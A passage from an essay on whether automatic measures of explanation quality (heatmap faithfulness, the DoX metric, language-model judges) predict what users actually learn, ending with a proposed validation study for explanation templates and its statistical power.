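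The researchers recruited 1,150 online workers and kept about 240 for each of three tasks after removing careless ones. Each person saw one of six kinds of heatmap, a control heatmap that ignored the model, or no heatmap. The researchers calculated a method's usefulness by dividing its users' accuracy by the accuracy of people without heatmaps, so a score of 1 means no benefit.

| Heatmap | Wolves and huskies | Leaves of two plant families | Two species of fox |
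|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Saliency | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × Input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

In the first task, the model relied on background features such as snow, which heatmaps made easy to see. Grad-CAM raised accuracy from about 62% to 82%. No method helped with the foxes, where half of the model's predictions were wrong. Saliency tied for last among the six methods on wolves but tied for first on leaves.

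Colin and colleagues then compared usefulness with a removal test of faithfulness. The relationship was weak and possibly negative, and the least useful methods in the first two tasks were among the most faithful. The similarity between the highlighted areas in the two classes did predict usefulness. If a heatmap marks the ears of both foxes, people still don't know which feature of the ears the model uses.

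Faithfulness may still matter, since the comparison had only six methods in each task, all of them serious attempts to describe the model. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, people learned much more from fully correct heatmaps than from ones that were 70% correct, but reducing correctness further had no meaningful effect. A measure could therefore rank two mediocre heatmaps correctly and still not predict what users gain from them, because both are below the level at which people learn anything.

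### Counting the questions an explanation answers

The most positive claim for an automatic measure comes from Sovrano and Vitali (2023), in *An Objective Metric for Explainable AI*. They start from the philosopher Peter Achinstein's view that to explain something is to answer questions about it. Their measure, Degree of Explainability or DoX, estimates how well a text answers general questions such as "why" and "how" about a list of topics. A program splits the text into short statements, and a language model rates from 0 to 1 how relevant each statement is to each question. The program removes near-duplicates, drops ratings below a threshold, and calculates:

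DoX = average over all topics and questions of (sum of the remaining ratings)

The worked example uses the sentence "Aspirin is used to treat pain and reduce inflammation because it inhibits the production of prostaglandins", two questions, four topics and a threshold of 0.5.

| Topic | "Why" | "How" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aspirin | 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4 | 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Prostaglandins | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
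| Pain | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Inflammation | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The DoX is (1.4 + 0.7 + 0 + 0)/4, or 0.525. Pain gets zero because the statement that aspirin treats pain has ratings of only 0.4 and 0.3.

DoX does not check whether the text is true, as Sovrano and Vitali acknowledge. For example, "The seriousness of the charge indicates a high risk" counts as an answer to "why" even if the model doesn't use the charge. The score also has no maximum, so adding relevant pages keeps raising it.

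DoX was tested using two earlier user studies with 192 participants in all. In one, 103 people used a system that had refused a loan application. Some saw a basic page that listed the factors to change, and others could also open explanations drawn from 58 web pages. In the other, 89 students used a system that predicts heart disease, with either a basic page or one of three versions that drew on 103 web pages. Everyone then took a multiple-choice quiz.

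The extra material raised DoX from 0.50 to 7.45 for the loan system and from 0.17 to 8.65 for the heart system. People with the extra material did significantly better on questions whose answers weren't in the basic pages. But this result was close to inevitable, since only they had pages with the answers, and it could also have been predicted from a simple word count.

Most of the quiz was not about the models either. Of the 18 questions on the heart system, 15 could not be answered from its basic page, including "What is LDL?" and "What are the causes of angina?" Someone could answer all 15 correctly without knowing how the system makes predictions.

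Sovrano and Vitali write that their experiments "clearly and undoubtedly" support DoX, but they report a correlation of 0.62 between DoX and quiz results, with a p-value of 0.38, which is far from significant. Those two numbers match a correlation over four data points, where the p-value of a correlation r is exactly 1 − |r|. Having 192 participants made each point more precise but did not increase the number of points.

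They suggest using DoX as an early check, since a text with a very low score is unlikely to help people later. That seems reasonable for finding gaps, because presenting a text better won't help a user whose question it doesn't answer.

### Language models as judges

A newer idea is to have a language model rate explanations as a person would. In *XAI-ARENA*, Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rate explanations from five methods, including SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals. They prompted it to act as a developer, data scientist, manager or end user and to score eight qualities from 1 to 7, which produced 17,252 sets of ratings.

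To see whether people agreed with the language model, the researchers asked 48 online participants to rate six explanations of predictions about one telephone customer. The main comparison used the four text-only explanations. Averaging over participants gave 32 human ratings (four explanations times eight qualities), which had a correlation of 0.69 with the language model's ratings.

Much of that agreement could come from differences between the qualities rather than between the explanations. Suppose people and the language model both give every explanation about 6 for clarity and 3 for transparency. The correlation across all ratings would be nearly perfect, even if the language model couldn't tell a good explanation from a bad one. A developer who wants to choose between explanations needs to know the correlation within each quality.

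| Quality | Correlation over the four explanations |
|---|---|
| Simplicity | 1.00 |
| Transparency | 1.00 |
| Faithfulness | 0.80 |
| Overall interpretability | 0.63 |
| Clarity | 0.39 |
| Help in adjusting trust | 0.20 |
| Help in taking the next step | −0.89 |

The last figure means the language model ranked the explanations in almost the opposite order from people. But even the perfect correlations are weak evidence. Four explanations can be ordered in only 24 ways, so a random order has a 1 in 24 chance of matching people's order exactly. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues call these figures exploratory for that reason. The four explanations also came from only two methods, SHAP and counterfactuals, each applied to two models.

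A deeper problem with the faithfulness ratings is that the language model could not examine the model being explained. It saw the explanation, some facts about the case, and the name of the method. The method accounted for about 87% of the variation in its ratings, with SHAP rated highest and LIME lowest. A language model that had merely learned SHAP's reputation could produce the same pattern. The faithfulness ratings had a correlation of only −0.13 with a removal test. They correlated much better with measures of stability (up to 0.75), but the researchers note that this may be because SHAP is more stable than LIME and also got higher ratings. Having the language model rate shuffled SHAP values under the SHAP label would show whether it was judging the explanation or the name.

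Ratings also differed between language models. For overall interpretability, GPT-5.4's ratings had a correlation of 0.67 with Claude Opus 4.7's but only 0.18 with Mistral Small 4's, and Claude's and Mistral's ratings were almost uncorrelated (−0.02). The main comparison with human ratings pooled all participants and all four roles, so it doesn't show that a language model told to act as a manager rates explanations as managers do.

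Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues propose using the language model's ratings to screen large numbers of explanations, while still studying the interesting ones with users. This would save work if low ratings reliably picked out explanations that people can't use, but four examples are too few to show whether they do.

### Agreement with ratings is not evidence of understanding

Even if a measure matched human ratings perfectly, the ratings might not reflect what people have learned. In the pension experiment by Shymanski and colleagues, people were about as satisfied with empty explanations as with ones that improved their decisions. Schuff and colleagues cite a similar result from Buçinca and colleagues (2020), whose participants found one of two decision aids more helpful and trusted it more, but made significantly better decisions with the other.

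It is tempting to reason that if a score predicts ratings, and ratings have something to do with understanding, the score must predict understanding. Correlations don't chain together like that. If the score has a correlation of a with ratings, and ratings have a correlation of b with understanding, the correlation between score and understanding can lie anywhere in this range:

ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

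If a is 0.69, as in the language-model study, and b is 0.32, the correlation between good decisions and feeling helped to understand in the pension experiment, the range is −0.46 to 0.91. The score could therefore be an excellent guide to understanding or a misleading one. A positive correlation between the two is guaranteed only if a² + b² is more than 1, and with these values the sum is 0.58.

Ratings are still a sensible measure if the developer wants to know whether people will tolerate an explanation. To measure whether people understand it, the developer has to give them a task that has a right answer.

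### Agents made better or worse on purpose

The right answer is often unknown because nobody fully understands the model. Dodge, Anderson and colleagues (2022) avoid this problem in *How Do People Rank Multiple Mutant Agents?* by making several versions of an AI agent that differ in a controlled way. They borrow the idea from software engineers, who deliberately insert faults into a program to see whether their tests catch them. People study explanations of these "mutant" agents and rank the agents from best to worst. The researchers then compare this ranking with the true one.

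Explanation resolution is the smallest difference in skill between two agents that an explanation helps people detect. The term comes from an analogy with a microscope, whose resolution is the smallest gap at which two points still look separate. Almost any explanation will help people tell an expert player from a beginner, but a high-resolution one also lets them distinguish two agents of nearly equal skill.

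A ranking can be scored by counting the agents in exactly the right place or by adding up how far each agent is from its right place, and the choice matters. With six agents, someone who swaps the third and fourth gets four places right and is off by two places in total. Someone who puts the worst agent first but keeps the others in order gets no places right and is off by ten in total, despite making only one mistake.

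In the study, ten people ranked six agents that played an expanded form of noughts and crosses. They had three interactive explanations, one of which showed how the agent had scored every square at each step of a game. They ranked the agents well overall but needed high-resolution explanations to tell similar agents apart. They varied widely in which explanations they relied on and which games they chose to examine. The study shows that the task is workable, but ten participants are too few to measure how much the explanations helped.

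The same method would work for the court templates. A developer could make worse versions of the classifier by reversing a random 10, 20 or 40% of its predictions, then ask judges which version is more reliable. The case-based template should help them tell, because reversing a prediction also reverses whether the matching people agree with it. If 40% of predictions were reversed, the self-refutation rate would rise from 16% to about 43%. The input-influence template would not help, since its list of weights would stay the same.

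If the developer instead made versions that gave more and more weight to race, the difference would be obvious in the list of weights but barely visible in the counts. A template's resolution therefore depends on the kind of fault, and the developer should plant faults that users need to find. Real faults may also be subtler than planted ones, so a good result is necessary but does not guarantee that people would notice a fault nobody had thought of.

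### A validation study for a template score

These pieces can be combined into a test of whether a score for templates predicts what users gain. For the court, it could work like this:

1. **Choose one need.** Suppose judges need to spot predictions that are wrong. Their result is the share of wrong predictions they reject minus the share of correct ones they reject. A judge who rejects 50% of the wrong predictions and 20% of the correct ones gets 30 points.
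2. **Build many templates for the same classifier.** They should include serious candidates of several kinds and some that are known to be bad, such as one that mentions only agreeing cases, one that swaps counts between defendants, and one that always says "The score reflects your record".
3. **Score every template over the whole test set.** The developer fixes the threshold and other settings, and publishes the scores before seeing any results from users.
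4. **Assign users to templates at random.** Each user sees explanations from one template. Another group sees only the predictions.
5. **Measure what users can do.** Everyone judges cases whose outcomes the researchers know, with enough rare cases, such as self-refuting explanations, to count.
6. **Correlate the scores with the results.** Each template supplies one score and one average result.

A different need would require a different task at step 5. For a developer who has to predict which of many moves a model will make next, the task could be prediction with partial credit. If researchers can agree on the payoffs of each decision, they could measure the value of users' decisions instead.

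The self-refutation rate could easily fail this test, because it favours the template that hides the people who disagree over the one that shows judges the full counts.

The known-bad templates test whether the score can detect obvious failures, but they can also make the score look better than it is. A score that can only separate nonsense from sense will still correlate highly with what users gain if the study includes many nonsense templates. The researchers should therefore also calculate the correlation for the serious candidates alone, because those are the ones a developer would be choosing between.

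### Why the number of templates matters more than the number of users

The score belongs to the template, so a study with four templates has four data points, however many people take part. For n templates, the smallest correlation that reaches the 5% significance level is:

r = t / √(t² + n − 2)

Here t is the usual critical value from statistical tables for n − 2 degrees of freedom. With four templates, t is 4.30, so r is 4.30/√(18.5 + 2), or 0.95. With ten templates, t is 2.31 and r is 0.63.

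| Templates | Correlation needed |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.95 |
| 6 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.63 |
| 15 | 0.51 |
| 25 | 0.40 |
| 50 | 0.28 |

More users do help in one way, because they make each template's average result more accurate. Noise in those averages lowers the correlation that the researchers can expect to see:

expected correlation ≈ true correlation × √(B / (B + W/m))

B is the variance between templates in their true average results, W is the variance between people who use the same template, and m is the number of people per template. Suppose the true correlation is 0.7, templates typically differ by 5 points (so B is 25), and people who use the same template typically differ by 15 points (so W is 225). The researchers can divide 900 people among the templates in different ways.

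| Design | Expected correlation | Correlation needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 templates, 225 people each | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| 10 templates, 90 people each | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| 25 templates, 36 people each | 0.63 | 0.40 |

With four templates, even a million people would only raise the expected correlation to 0.70. The chance of a significant result is only slightly above 50% with ten templates and about 90% with 25. Even with 25, the estimate would be rough, because an observed correlation of 0.63 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.31 to 0.82.

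Researchers could get a tiny p-value from only four templates by treating each of the 900 people as a separate data point. But this would show only that the templates work differently, and any measure that ranks them in the right order would fit that result. Four templates have 24 possible orders, so a worthless measure has a one in 24 chance of ranking them perfectly. The literature contains more than 400 automatic measures, and if all of them were worthless and unrelated to one another, about 17 would still rank the four templates perfectly.

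The templates also have to differ in more than wording. Twenty-five rewordings of the same counts would probably get similar scores and similar results, so they would be closer to one data point than to 25.

None of the studies above has this design. Colin and colleagues come closest, with random assignment, a control that ignores the model, and a test of what people had learned. But they compared only six methods per task, so a correlation would have to reach 0.81 to be statistically significant, and the study could easily have missed a useful relationship between faithfulness and understanding. Schuff and colleagues compared 15 systems, which lowers the threshold to 0.51, but they collected ratings and did not test understanding.

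Money is not the main obstacle to testing templates on online workers. Colin and colleagues put the cost of testing one method on one task at about $50 for roughly 30 people, so testing 25 templates would cost $1,250. Judges are much harder to recruit, but the developer could run the full study with lay people and then give judges only a few templates from the top and bottom of the ranking. If the judges did no better with the top templates than with the bottom ones, the study would have validated the score only for lay people.
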